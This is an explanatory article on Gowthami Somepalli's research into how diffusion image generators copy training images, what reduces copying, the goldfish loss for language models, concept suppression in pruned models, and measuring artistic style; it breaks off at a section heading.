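# Gowthami Somepalli's research on copying by image generators and on defenses for language models

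## Gowthami Somepalli and the finding that image generators copy training images

Gowthami Somepalli is a machine-learning researcher best known for studying whether image generators reproduce their training images. They earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. By their own account, they then spent eight years in industry and turned to machine learning while building fashion-recommendation tools at a start-up. From August 2019 to December 2024, Somepalli did a PhD in computer science at the University of Maryland under Tom Goldstein. Somepalli's undated CV lists a research post at Adobe from 2025 to the present, working on the company's Firefly image generators. Somepalli may since have moved to World Labs. Stackforce's *Gowthami Somepalli*, a profile on a recruiting site, lists the Adobe job as ending in February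 2026 and World Labs as the employer from March, but the CV does not confirm this.

Somepalli's dissertation, *Understanding Failure Modes of Deep Learning Models* (2024), starts from the premise that some faults of neural networks persist as the networks get bigger. Three of its chapters are papers on whether image generators copy training images, why they copy them, and how well they imitate artists' styles. Another chapter is about whether training a classifier twice gives the same result. Somepalli also co-authored a 2023 paper on defending language models against jailbreaks, which is not part of the dissertation.

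### Diffusion models and what they retain

These generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, the software mixes random noise ε into a clean image x, and a neural network predicts the noise from the mixture x′ = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε. Here a ranges from 1 (the clean image) down towards 0 (pure noise), and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the true ε. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically over dozens of steps. The network is not explicitly trained to store images, but its training set is finite, and it can lower its error on those images by memorizing them individually.

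Most popular generators also take text as input, which is called text conditioning. During training, a separate language encoder turns each image's caption into numbers, which the network receives along with the noisy image. When someone later uses the generator, their prompt replaces the caption. Text conditioning requires an enormous number of captioned images. LAION, the collection used to train the open generator Stable Diffusion, supplies billions of images and captions scraped from the web, too many for anyone to check by hand who owns each image.

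A network can memorize an image, in the sense of retaining that specific training example, without ever producing it. An investigator may be able to detect this from the outside, for instance by noticing that the model denoises a certain photograph suspiciously well. Far more images may be detectable this way than can be recovered from the model's output. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, and recovered 2.5% of the dataset by generating about a million images. But a test for whether a given picture had been in the training set recognized about 70% of the true members, while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. Somepalli's first study of diffusion models is only about the images that the models produce.

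### What counts as a copy, and how to find one

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied whether and how often diffusion models copy their training data in ordinary use. They released the paper in December 2022 and presented it the next year at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference.

Somepalli's team defines replication in terms of objects. A generated image replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes that data augmentation could produce. (Augmentation is the routine practice of flipping, cropping, blurring or recoloring training images to get more use out of them.) A new scene containing a sofa from a training photograph therefore counts, even if everything around the sofa is original. The team chose objects because intellectual-property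 disputes are likely to depend on them. They left out style because judgments of style are highly subjective, style alone is typically not treated as infringement, and many images, such as plain unfiltered photographs, have no well-defined style to copy. The word "identically" still leaves a gray area, and the team says that how much similarity is enough depends partly on the observer.

No one can compare thousands of generated images with millions of training images by eye, so researchers use descriptors. A descriptor is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. The similarity score for two images is the inner product of their lists, computed by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Existing descriptors had been built for different jobs, and it was unclear which would detect copied objects, so Somepalli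 and colleagues tested ten of them on ten datasets.

Five of the datasets were existing collections for image search: landmarks in Oxford and Paris, bird species, toys and other objects, and a general mixture. None of these quite tests for copying, since two photographs of the same church are not copies of each other. So Somepalli's team built five more in which they knew what had been copied. In one, they pasted a square from one picture into another. In two others, they kept a fragment of an image (a small square or one triangular half) and had a diffusion model paint in the rest. For the hardest two, they cut out a real object or its background along the object's outline, flipped, blurred or recolored it, and pasted it into an unrelated picture, often resized and moved.

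SSCD, a descriptor built for copy detection, did best on four of the five copying datasets. On the two hard ones it scored 67 and 66 out of 100, compared with 46 and 45 for DINO, a descriptor that learns from unlabeled images, and about 20 and 18 for CLIP, a popular general-purpose descriptor. These results are more useful than the average rank across all ten datasets, which was 4.2 for SSCD and 4.1 for both DINO and Swin, an image classifier. SSCD was the worst of the ten descriptors at matching birds of the same species, but that is a point in its favor here, since a copy detector should not flag two pictures merely because both show a sparrow.

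A different scoring method, called the split product, helped DINO perform as well as it did. To justify the method, Somepalli and coauthors consider a generated image that contains a car copied from one training photograph and a tree copied from another. A good detector should place the generated image very close to both photographs. Ordinary descriptor distances, however, obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two photographs cannot exceed the sum of their distances to the generated image. If both of those distances are tiny, the photographs must also be close to each other, though they have nothing in common. A detector that uses such distances must therefore either miss some of the copying or find resemblances that do not exist.

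The split product cuts each descriptor into chunks, takes the inner product of each pair of corresponding chunks, and keeps only the highest. For example, a generated image might have the descriptor (car, tree), and its two sources (car, road) and (field, tree). If unrelated chunks score 0, the generated image scores a perfect 1 against the first source because of the car chunk and against the second because of the tree chunk, while the two sources score 0 against each other. An ordinary inner product over the whole descriptor, scaled to a maximum of 1, would give the generated image only 0.5 against each source. In practice, the chunks are the separate outputs that a vision transformer (the kind of network DINO uses) produces for different patches of the image. A drawback is that split-product matches tend to be looser, including content that is similar in meaning as well as content that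 is identical pixel for pixel.

### From 300 faces to Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues first used the detectors to look for copying in diffusion models trained on small datasets. They trained models without captions on 300 and on 3,000 photographs from Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity faces, and used an existing model trained on all 30,000. They generated 10,000 faces from each model and found the closest training image to each face. As a baseline, they measured how similar the training photographs were to one another, because faces in similar poses resemble each other even without copying.

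The model trained on 300 photographs mostly produced near-duplicates of them. The model trained on 3,000 still produced blatant copies, but infrequently. The full-set model's faces were on average no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to each other. Even among the 20 closest matches, the researchers saw strong likenesses but no identical pictures. Models of flower photographs followed the same trend. Training used every photograph 4,000 times for both of the smaller face models, so fewer repetitions per picture do not explain the drop in copying between them, although their learning rates also differed. The comparison with the full-set model is less exact because other people trained it with their own settings.

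This suggests that enough training data prevents copying, and the next experiment seemed to support that. Somepalli's team took a published diffusion model that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The model generates images by category instead of by caption. The team picked 100 categories at random, made 1,000 images in each, and found no exact copies. The highest similarity scores reached about 0.65, in categories such as theater curtains, peacocks and bananas, where the real photographs also look much alike.

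Somepalli and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had been trained on far more images than the other models. Its developers trained it on over 2 billion LAION images, then refined it on 600 million that an automatic filter had rated as attractive. Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from LAION, generated one image for each, and searched for matches among 12 million highly rated LAION images. They used SSCD for the search because it was much faster, according to Somepalli's dissertation. About 170 of the 9,000 generated images, or 1.88%, had a match with a score above 0.5.

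Somepalli's team found that some of the generated images plainly copied training images. One reproduced a furnished wall from a training image and changed only the painting on it. Others put a new subject in front of a copied background. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to an unrelated prompt reproduced a particular sofa from LAION about 20% of the time. None of the 9,000 generated images matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. The copies came from other training images, so a user has no simple way to guess what is being copied, or from whom.

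### Testing the 1.88% figure

With 9,000 images, sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The larger doubts are about what the researchers searched, which prompts they used, and what a score of 0.5 means.

The 1.88% figure is too low, partly because the search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, and didn't count copies of anything else. For example, Somepalli and her coauthors note that Stable Diffusion readily generates Munch's *The Scream*, which is among the 600 million images but not the 12 million. SSCD also misses some copies, likely including collages, because they used it with the ordinary inner product, the score their car-and-tree argument warns about.

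The prompts, on the other hand, could make copying look more common than it is in ordinary use. A LAION caption can contain a phrase that the model associates with one specific picture, as with the sofa, and people who write their own prompts may use such phrases less often. Somepalli and her coauthors acknowledged this, but added that experienced users also like stock phrases ("35mm", an artist's name) that are common in LAION.

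Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, partly settled the matter by testing prompts from real users. They sampled 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public archive of Stable Diffusion prompts, ran them through version 2.1, and searched about 400 million training images for matches. About 1.2% of the generated images scored above 0.5 for similarity. One prompt, for a flower made of fire on a black background, produced a close match to an existing picture of orchids, which the prompt did not mention.

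Some of the 1,200 are false alarms. SSCD was trained mostly on real photographs, and the authors show that it makes mistakes on cartoons, images with very simple textures, and pictures that share only a style. They do not report how many of the 1,200 are mistakes, and the earlier study did not count how many of its 170 a person would call copies. Both percentages are therefore rates of suspected copying.

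The fall from 1.88% to 1.2% can't be attributed simply to the switch from LAION captions to real prompts, because the model and the search also changed. Version 2.1 was trained on data with many duplicate images removed, which should reduce copying, since duplicated images and captions are among its causes. The search covered over 30 times as many images, which gave each generated image more chances of a match, true or false. These changes affect the rate in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. The 2023 count does show that suspicious matches at a rate of around one in a hundred were not just a by-product of prompting the model with captions from its training data.

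The cut-off of 0.5 is also somewhat doubtful. It came from inspecting Stable Diffusion's images, where copying was common above that score. In the ImageNet experiment, scores reached 0.65 although no exact copies were found. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the paper does not name the descriptor behind the 0.65, and the ImageNet matches it prints come from DINO with the split product, whose scores run on a different scale from SSCD's. Still, 0.5 is not a general threshold for copying, and anyone who applies it to another descriptor, or to a subject where all pictures look alike, needs to check it again by eye.

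### Near-exact copies

At about the same time, Carlini's group, mostly at Google and DeepMind, used a much stricter definition of copying, which required a generated image to match a training image almost pixel for pixel across the whole frame. They measured the root-mean-square difference between pixel values and set the limit at 0.15. A new and perfectly recognizable portrait of Barack Obama does not count as a copy under this definition, and the copied sofa in a new room probably wouldn't either.

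Carlini and colleagues also looked for the worst case. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, because a model is much more likely to memorize those, and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Their method for finding likely copies needs no access to the training images. Different random starting points should give different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 came out nearly identical, the model had probably memorized the image. They then compared the candidates with the real training images and found 94 copies within the limit. Inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by hand added 13, bringing the total to 107. Most showed a recognizable person. The same procedure on Imagen, a larger Google model, yielded 23 copies from only 1,000 captions.

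Carlini and colleagues found copies for 107 of 350,000 captions, or about 0.03%. This does not refute the Maryland study's 1.88%, because the Maryland group counts reused objects and Carlini's group counts only whole pictures. Carlini and colleagues describe the Maryland study as being about "style copying", but that study's definition of copying excludes style. Nor is 0.03% a rate for ordinary use, since the captions were chosen to provoke copying. The stricter study does provide more certainty, since its 107 near-identical pictures leave little room for dispute, while people can disagree about whether a pair of images with an SSCD score of 0.52 is a copy.

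### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Imagen date from 2022, so the rates above are weak evidence about the image generators people use in late 2026. Memorization researchers have been slow to move on to newer models. *You Don't Need All That Attention*, a March 2026 paper on suppressing memorized images, runs its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, with 500 examples that Ryan Webster identified in 2023. It describes verbatim copying as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, and therefore studies only "template" cases for version 2.0, in which the model reuses a picture's layout and varies the details. For the claim that verbatim copying is rarer, it cites Webster's 2023 paper rather than a new measurement.

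That shift, if anything, makes the object-level definition more relevant. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (May 2026) cites work that distinguishes global memorization, of a whole image, from local memorization, of a part, and finds local memorization harder to detect and reduce. Somepalli has also continued to work on measuring memorization. Their entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists them as a co-author of *SolidMark* (2025), a paper on evaluating image memorization in generative models.

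A count like the one from 2023, with real prompts and a search through a large share of the training images, would be useful for a current generator, but outsiders can't do one if the training set is closed. Somepalli's group could search LAION because it was public. Carlini's group, which included several Google employees, could check Imagen even though it was trained partly on private data.

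## Why image generators copy, and what reduces it

The most obvious cause of copying is duplication. LAION contains some pictures many times over, so a model trains on them far more than on others. In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues generated 1,000 images and found the closest training image to each. They counted training images as duplicates of each other if their SSCD score was above 0.95. When a generated image and its closest match scored above 0.5, which made it a likely copy, the match had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image from the highly rated part of LAION. The average across all the closest matches was only 3.1, but most of them were not copied, so this low figure does not rule out duplication as a cause.

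Copying is associated with heavy duplication in the training data, but it also happens without it. The models that the team trained on a few hundred faces or flowers copied heavily, even though such small collections are unlikely to contain duplicates. Duplication matters only when it is uneven, so that the model trains on some images more often than others. If every image in a dataset appeared 1,000 times, training for the same number of steps should give the same model as if every image appeared once. The team suspected that Stable Diffusion copies because of uneven duplication combined with long training and text conditioning.

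### Captions as keys

The paper that Somepalli and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 is largely about the role of text. In a slice of 8 million images from LAION, they found about 50 groups of near-identical pictures, each with at least 250 members, and gave Stable Diffusion 40 captions from each group as prompts. Version 1.4 reproduced some of these pictures, but only from groups whose captions were also alike. Version 2.1, which was trained on deduplicated data, reproduced almost none, but it still produced suspected copies for about 1.2% of real users' prompts.

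To test causes directly, the team had to train many models, and training them all from scratch would have cost far too much. They instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, meaning they continued its training on a small dataset. One dataset was Imagenette, which has photographs from ten ImageNet categories, and another was a random sample of 10,000 captioned LAION images. Each run took 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, so the model saw each picture in the LAION sample about 160 times. The team then generated 4,000 images from each model, using the same captions as in training.

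They summarized each run with a dataset similarity score, the 95th percentile of the generated images' similarity scores. A value of 0.6 means that one image in twenty scores 0.6 or more against its closest training image. An average would be less useful, because many original images would hide a few copies.

On Imagenette, the team compared four kinds of caption: "An image" for every image, the name of the image's category, an individual description from a captioning model called BLIP, and six random tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen for each image. The fixed caption led to the least copying and the BLIP descriptions to the most. Six random tokens single out an image at least as well as a description, but they led to less copying than BLIP, so copying also seems to increase when the caption fits the picture. In most runs, the team left the text encoder unchanged. When they trained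 it too, copying rose for every kind of caption, especially the BLIP and random ones.

Somepalli's group concluded that a highly specific caption acts as a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. One would expect this of a model that had learned its training task perfectly. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) gives the formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training error. Given a noisy image x at noise level σ, this denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, where each image y has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), so nearer images count for more. If it is also given a caption, it averages only the training images with that caption. If only one image has that caption, the denoiser returns that image at any noise level. Real networks can produce new images because they only approximate this denoiser.

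The next experiment seems to contradict the first, because diverse captions reduced copying instead of increasing it. Somepalli and colleagues made the model five times as likely to train on certain LAION images. When each of these images kept a single caption, the dataset similarity score rose from 0.638 (without duplication) to 0.663. When the caption varied among 20 BLIP descriptions of the same image, the score fell to 0.576, and duplicating the images more heavily lowered it further.

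The effect depends on whether captions vary between images or for the same image. When each image has its own single caption, the model trains on the same pairing every time, so the caption becomes a stronger cue for that image. Giving one image many captions spreads the training across them. With 21 captions for each picture in the LAION sample, the model would train on each pairing only about eight times instead of 160. Short machine-written descriptions may also fit several pictures, which makes them weaker cues for any one of them.

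Varying the captions probably only delays copying. The ideal denoiser would still return the right picture for each of its 21 captions if no other image shared them. In the team's runs, copying increased with longer training, but more slowly when captions varied. The captions also have to be really different from one another. The team suspects that on Imagenette, BLIP's 20 descriptions of each picture were so alike that using them was close to ordinary duplication.

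Simple pictures also seem easier to memorize. For the LAION sample without duplication, the team compared each generated image's similarity score with the complexity of its closest training image, measured by the variation in pixel intensity and by file size after JPEG compression. The correlations were −0.32 and −0.29, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the scores. Even this may overstate the effect, because SSCD's false alarms on simple textures would produce the same pattern without any copying.

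### Weakening the keys

If specific captions cause copying, altering the captions should reduce it. Somepalli and colleagues tried this during training and also afterwards, by changing the user's prompt. The table gives each method's dataset similarity score on the LAION sample, and lower scores are better. In the last two columns, the model was five times as likely to train on the duplicated images.

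| Method | No duplication | Duplicated images, varied captions | Duplicated images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.663 |
| **During training** | | | |
| Use 20 extra captions for every image | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Add noise to the encoded caption | 0.560 | 0.508 | 0.598 |
| Sometimes replace the whole caption with random words | 0.565 | 0.586 | 0.580 |
| Insert or substitute random words | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.669 |
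| Repeat a word of the caption | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| **When generating** | | | |
| Add noise to the encoded prompt | 0.615 | 0.553 | 0.639 |
| Insert or substitute random words | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.555 |
| Repeat a word of the prompt | 0.576 | 0.522 | 0.602 |
| Insert random numbers | 0.556 | 0.497 | 0.568 |

Extra captions worked best by a wide margin. (The two scores of 0.470 come from the same set-up, since every image gets many captions either way.) For a model that is already trained, the best method was to add random words to the prompt, which makes it less like the caption the model memorized. For instance, "Wall View 003" became "Wall disappointment View part senator 003 historian".

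Adding random words to captions did not have the same benefit during training. It left the score at 0.638 without duplication and raised it from 0.576 to 0.645 for duplicated images with varied captions. The model may have learned to recognize a caption despite a few stray words, which would explain the lack of benefit but not the increase. The team gives no explanation, and the table has no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

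Any loss in image quality or prompt fit looks modest. FID measures how closely generated images match real ones as a group, and lower is better. With extra captions and no duplication, it improved from 18.72 to 16.63. The team compared generated images with the training set, so a model can improve its FID by copying, but here copying fell as well. Random words in the prompt barely changed FID but lowered the CLIP score, a measure of how well images fit their prompts, from 30.52 to 29.54. Noise in the training captions worsened FID to 20.63.

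It is harder to say how much these methods would help a commercial generator. The fine-tuned models copied far more than Stable Diffusion does in ordinary use. Without these changes, more than 5% of their images scored above 0.5, compared with about 1.2% for version 2.1 on real prompts. Their training also repeated each picture in a small set 160 times, and the team prompted them with captions from that set. A method that delays memorization in these conditions might work better or worse in a long training run on billions of images. The team advises developers to test the methods on their own systems before relying on them.

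### Later evidence on causes

Some of this evidence comes from models trained from scratch, which avoids part of the problem with fine-tuning. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a model without labels on all 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and none of its output was copied from them. When they gave every picture its own label, over 65% of the output was copied, though the labels held no information about the pictures and only distinguished one from another. Gu's group also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1,000 Imagenette photographs. About 2.9% of the output was copied when every caption was "a picture", and 10.7% when the captions named the category. With 2,000 photographs, both rates were below 0.3%.

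Gu's group found that random category labels caused about as much copying as true ones, whereas in Somepalli's experiment random captions caused less copying than BLIP's captions. The text encoder may explain the difference. Gu's CIFAR-10 models could learn their own representation of each label, but Somepalli's relied on an existing encoder's representation of six meaningless tokens. Copying with random captions did rise markedly when Somepalli's group trained the encoder.

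Later work also confirms that duplication is a strong cause of copying. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose training data contained between 2 and 800 copies of each of 64 images. These copies made up no more than about a quarter of the data, but a third of the model's output (16,605 of 50,000 pictures) copied them. A model can memorize its duplicated images while still producing new pictures from the rest, according to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), so a large dataset does not protect every image in it.

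Training on more pictures generally reduces copying, and *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. The researchers trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset, while copying began after roughly 300 steps for each picture in it. With enough pictures, a developer can therefore stop training after good images appear but before copying begins. More data delayed copying even when every model had seen each of its pictures equally often. Similarly, the Maryland group's face models copied much less when trained on 3,000 photographs than on 300, despite equal repetition. But these experiments treat all pictures alike, and a picture with many duplicates or a unique caption may be copied much sooner.

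Copying also depends on what happens partway through generation. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which copied in 92.2% of samples, with one trained on 50,000, which never copied. When they replaced the first model with the second at medium noise levels only, copying dropped to 0%. The reverse swap raised it from 0% to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise made almost no difference. They then trained a model less at medium noise, which substantially reduced copying while preserving image quality. Developers could use this method to reduce copying without changing captions, though the swap experiment used small images and only 256 samples per condition.

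### Copies that survive the fixes

Researchers have also tried to remove memorized pictures from trained models by switching off neurons, pruning weights or fine-tuning. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested three such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 500 prompts known to trigger copying. They compared the foreground and background of each picture separately with training images. Most of the methods removed over 90% of the whole-picture copies and much of the background copying, but copied foregrounds persisted. Those still count as copies under Somepalli's object-based definition. Di's group did not test the caption methods, so it is unclear whether copied foregrounds also persist with those.

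A caption can apparently act as a key to a whole group of training pictures. When Di's group generated 20 images from one prompt, the results matched as many as 17 different training pictures, usually of similar things, such as one company's carpets. Blocking one picture may therefore leave the others. With the same prompts, the newer Stable Diffusion 3 copied very little even without a fix, but Di and colleagues warn that it may have memorized pictures under other prompts.

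### The goldfish loss

Somepalli later co-authored a paper on memorization in language models, *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024). Language models learn by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The "goldfish loss" leaves out some of the tokens, typically one in four. The model still reads them as context for later predictions, but it is never trained to produce them at those points.

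When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. A model that has memorized a text well enough to get each token right with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If it had to guess every third token and 95% of those guesses were right, which is a generous assumption, the chance would fall to about 1%.

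The omissions must be the same whenever a passage recurs. If they were random each time, the model would eventually learn every token across the copies. Hans and colleagues therefore apply a fixed mathematical function to the preceding 13 tokens to determine whether to omit the next one. With fewer tokens, the model would fail to learn common phrases. With seven, for example, it might never learn to put "Power" at the end of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

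In an extreme test, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each 100 times. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each, into 20 billion tokens of training text. A smaller model trained with the goldfish loss recited the passages hardly better than one that had never seen them, and its benchmark results were about the same as with ordinary training. The main drawback is extra computing, because omitting a quarter of the tokens means processing 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion.

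The method is better at preventing recitation than at hiding what was in the training data. One test for whether the model had trained on a given passage still identified over 60% of the passages it had trained on, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. A text can also leak if the training data contains slightly different versions of it and the method omits different tokens from each.

Hans's team left open whether the method would work on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method cut exact recitation to about the level of unseen text in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Recitation rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorized some of the Wikipedia text in its original training.

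### Suppressing concepts in smaller generators

Somepalli also co-authored *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on unwanted content in compressed image generators that was published at CVPR in 2025. Developers prune a diffusion model by removing parts so that it needs less computing power to run. They then repair the damage through distillation, which trains the smaller model to match the original's output. Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues show that the smaller model can still produce unwanted styles and subjects even if the data used for the repair contains none of them, because it learns them from the original.

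The usual remedy is to repair the model and then remove the concept, but removal can undo some of the repair. Shirkavand's team therefore alternated between the two, with 20 repair steps per removal step. They used this method to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pruned to 80% of its computation. It reduced similarity to those styles to 39, compared with 53 for the best two-stage method, on a scale where the repaired model scored 100. FID on unrelated images stayed at 22.2, whereas that two-stage method worsened it to 27.9.

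The advantage was smaller for sexual content. On two sets of prompts designed to get around the removal, the best two-stage method suppressed 94% and 98% of explicit images. The new method suppressed 92% and 94% but did less damage to other pictures. Both methods require developers to name in advance what they want to remove. Somepalli and colleagues raised that objection to concept removal in 2023, calling it impractical for protecting billions of varied training images.

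## Measuring artistic style, and the copyright dispute

Many artists worry that image generators imitate their style, which a generator can do without copying any particular picture. Copy detectors are little help in measuring this kind of imitation. Researchers often train the network that produces descriptors by showing it two versions of one picture, with different colors or blur, and rewarding it for giving both similar descriptors. The network learns to recognize the subject and ignore color and texture, which are much of what people mean by style.

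In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a descriptor specifically for style, called Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD). The paper appeared at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, as *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*.

### Learning style from artists' names

Somepalli's team defines style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colors, brushwork, composition and perspective. In most of their tests, two pictures count as the same style if the same artist made both. The team chose this rule because it supplies labels for training, and they say it is "certainly not a golden truth". One drawback is that Picasso's cubist paintings count as the same style as his other work but a different style from Braque's.

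To get labeled pictures, the team started from 12 million highly rated LAION images and a list of about 5,600 artists, movements and media that Stable Diffusion users often mention. They kept the images whose captions contained at least one of these terms, and dropped terms with more than 100,000 matches, such as "photograph". They used SSCD to find near-duplicates, kept one image from each group and gave it all the group's tags. The resulting dataset, LAION-Styles (renamed ContraStyles in the published version), has 511,921 images and 3,840 tags. Some tags are wrong or missing, because a caption may leave out the artist or name an artist the picture only imitates.

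CSD learns from these tags through a multi-label contrastive loss. For each pair of images i and j in a training batch, the software computes the similarity s_ij of their descriptors. It also sets ŝ_ij to 1 if the images share at least one tag and to 0 if they share none. The loss for the pair is

L = −ŝ_ij · log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where k runs over every image in the batch except i, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. (This is the standard form of the loss. The printed formula has what look like misprints.) The loss is small when j is much closer to i than the other images are. Suppose that j has a similarity of 0.8 to i, and that the batch contains only one other image. If that image has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is about 0.05, but if it also has 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. Training therefore pulls together images that share a tag and pushes the others away.

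The team added a second loss, with a weight of 0.2, that needs no tags. As in ordinary training, it rewards the network for giving similar descriptors to two versions of the same image. Here, though, the versions differ only in size, rotation and mirroring. The team left out blur and color changes because they alter an image's style, and a network trained with them would learn to ignore such changes.

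### How well CSD recognizes artists

The main test used WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists. It measured how often a descriptor's closest match for a given work, among 64,090 candidates, was by the same artist. CSD's was 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a CLIP network of the same size, 36.0% for SSCD and 0.09% for random guessing. Many of CSD's mistakes are understandable, such as confusing Monet with Sisley, another impressionist landscape painter. The training data for both CSD and CLIP probably included some of these paintings, so accuracy may be lower for little-known artists.

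CSD starts as a CLIP network, and only training with both losses improved on CLIP. In a smaller version, CLIP alone scored 52.2% on WikiArt. Further training with only the loss that uses tags lowered the score to 51.8%, and training with only the loss that doesn't lowered it to 49.1%. Using both raised it to 56.2%.

The team also compared CSD with 30 people with no experience of the task. Each question showed one picture and four possible matches, only one by the same artist, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. CSD did best, and the participants did worse than every descriptor except SSCD. This means that CSD can pick up likenesses that an ordinary viewer would miss.

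It is too early to say how CSD compares with newer measures. In *DiffSim*, Song, Liu and Shou (2025) take their descriptors from a diffusion model and report leading results on style similarity. Their opening chart compares DiffSim with CLIP, DINO and the older measure LPIPS, so it does not show whether DiffSim is better than CSD.

### Tracing generated images to artists

CSD is much worse at matching generated images to artists. Somepalli's team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 4,000 images for each type of prompt, then found each image's closest match in LAION-Styles. They counted a match as correct if it shared a tag with the prompt.

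| Prompt | CSD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "A painting in the style of" an artist | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| A woman in an artist's style | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| A house in an artist's style | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| A dog in an artist's style | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Real users' prompts | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Some of the errors had causes other than CSD. Some correct matches counted as wrong because the caption didn't name the artist, or because "Van Gogh" and "Vincent van Gogh" were separate tags. Sometimes the generated image lacked the style requested in the prompt, so CSD couldn't detect it.

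On the other hand, copied content probably inflates the 24.5%. When the prompt asked only for a painting in the style of Warhol, Stable Diffusion always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and for Klimt it always produced *The Kiss*. Such images are easier to match because they share a subject with the original as well as a style. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt specified a dog, which few of the artists were known for painting, though part of the fall may be because Stable Diffusion imitates a style less well on an unfamiliar subject.

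The team gives conflicting accounts of which prompts lead to the most style copying. In their analysis of real users' prompts, they report that noticeable style copying typically occurred only with shorter prompts that included the artist's usual subjects. In their conclusion, they say complex prompts lead to more style copying than simple ones. The published version still contains both statements. The matching rates fit the first statement better, but the simple prompts and the users' prompts also differ in their tags, and the team did not test the effect of length separately.

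In a small experiment with a newer model, SDXL Turbo, the team named two artists in each prompt. The result usually looked more like the work of the artist whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated better, whichever name came first. In one exception, Picasso's style dominated Klimt's, although Klimt had the slightly higher score.

### Scores for 96 artists

CSD can also measure how well a generator imitates an artist. The team chose 96 artists, mostly from WikiArt, and averaged the descriptors of each artist's paintings to get a "prototype". They then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in each artist's style and took the inner product of each generated image's descriptor with that artist's prototype. An artist's score is the average of these inner products over several images.

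Suppose, for simplicity, that descriptors have only two entries and that an artist made two paintings, with descriptors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The prototype is their average, (0.9, 0.3). A generated image with the descriptor (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.90, while one with (0, 1) scores 0.30.

After looking through the generated images, the team hypothesized that a score below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent, and that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. They give no error rates for these thresholds. The thresholds may also work badly for an artist whose style changed a lot, because the prototype averages over periods that look nothing alike.

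Leonid Afremov and Georges Seurat were among the artists with high scores, and the generated images resembled their work. Scores stayed similar when the prompt also asked for a woman, which suggests that the scores reflect more than the subject. Among artists who scored above 0.7, scores tended to fall less when the prompt asked for a dog if the artist's own paintings were more varied, with a correlation of 0.57. Somepalli and colleagues take this as a sign that generators can more easily apply such artists' styles to new subjects, but they describe the analysis as preliminary.

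### Did Stability AI remove the low-scoring artists?

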